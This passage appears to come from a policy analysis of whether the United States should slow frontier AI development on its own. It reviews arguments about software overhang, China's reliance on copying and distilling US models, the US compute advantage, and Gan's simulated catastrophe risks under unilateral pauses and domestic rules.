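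*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026), by another member of the group, explains why the group prefers slowing research to delaying training runs. If researchers keep improving their methods while training is on hold, the improvements accumulate as a "software overhang". After a one-year ban on large runs, the first new model would get a year of better methods at once, which published estimates suggest is equivalent to 3 to 60 times as much compute. Rivals could also steal the unused methods in the meantime. The same problem could affect Anthropic's six-week delay, since the company has not said that its researchers would stop looking for better methods.

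### Whether slowing the leader slows everyone

The usual objection to slowing down alone is that rivals will catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused by itself, it might have about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. This estimate is the current US lead, and it assumes that Chinese companies would keep going at the same speed.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse methods to steal. For other restrictions, this effect is called negative leakage. Gan's model includes it, which is why the follower needs 12 months to close a six-month gap. The effect grows gradually, because the follower still has just as much to copy on the day the leader stops as it did the day before.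 The follower is left with only its own research, which at first supplied about a fifth of its progress, when the gap has nearly closed.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, make the point that the current gap says little about what would happen if American companies slowed down. What matters is how much of China's progress is homegrown and how much comes from the United States, through smuggled chips, espionage and above all distillation. The delay to Z.AI's next model is one sign that distillation matters, but a single late model is not enough to tell whether copying accounts for 80% of Chinese progress or 20%, and the case for slowing down alone is much stronger at 80%.

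Parrack (2026), *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, bases its case for slowing down mainly on the American lead in compute. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and a leading American company has perhaps 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Because extra compute has diminishing returns, Parrack estimates that the American company's research is about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The company could therefore match Chinese research with a fraction of its compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers. This works only if China cannot copy the results. Parrack concedes that the American lead is "functionally illusory" if China can steal the models or methods behind it, and that American companies are not on track to secure them against a state.

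In Gan's simulations, a one-sided pause at first reduces risk almost as much as a mutual one. The chance of a global catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 29% if the leader alone pauses for 12 months and does safety research, and 27% if both do. After 12 months the leader has to restart or lose its lead, whereas a mutual pause can continue. These figures optimistically assume that the first country to finish can stop the other's AI from causing a catastrophe. Without that assumption, the leader's pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%, because the follower still builds equally powerful AI with less safety research.

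### Domestic rules that could backfire

Lifland and colleagues suggest several rules that the United States could impose on its own companies. One would let them use only older models for AI research, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier. Anthropic's promised 14-day wait is a much shorter version of this delay. Another rule would cap the risk a company may create each month, as judged by outside assessors. The group considers the risk cap its best option if regulators can carry it out well.

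Gan tested versions of both. When the model includes only the leader, the rule on older models lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 68%, and the risk cap lowers it to 65%. When a follower is racing at the same time, the two rules raise the global risk from 80% to 87% and 97%, respectively. Both rules slow the leader most near the end, when its AI is most capable and most dangerous. That gives the follower time to catch up, which leaves the world with two very dangerous programs instead of one. A rule that holds research to 5% of the leader's compute throughout, with 25% for safety, spreads the delay more evenly and lowers the global risk to 41%.

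This is a useful warning, but the increase in risk depends on the same optimistic assumption about the first country to finish. Without that assumption, the risk is 99% in a race, 99% under the risk cap and 97% under the rule on older models, so neither rule increases it. The 5% rule still gives the lowest risk, at 86%.

Gan also compares two ways of slowing the follower. Halving the growth of its research capacity, a rough stand-in for chip controls, adds 1.3 months to its catch-up time and lowers the global risk by 4.8 percentage points if the leader uses the extra time to pause. Halving diffusion adds 2.9 months and lowers the risk by 11.2 points. If copying matters anywhere near as much as Gan assumes, a country that wants to slow down alone may gain more from protecting its models and methods than from tightening chip controls, though Gan does not account for the drawbacks of either.
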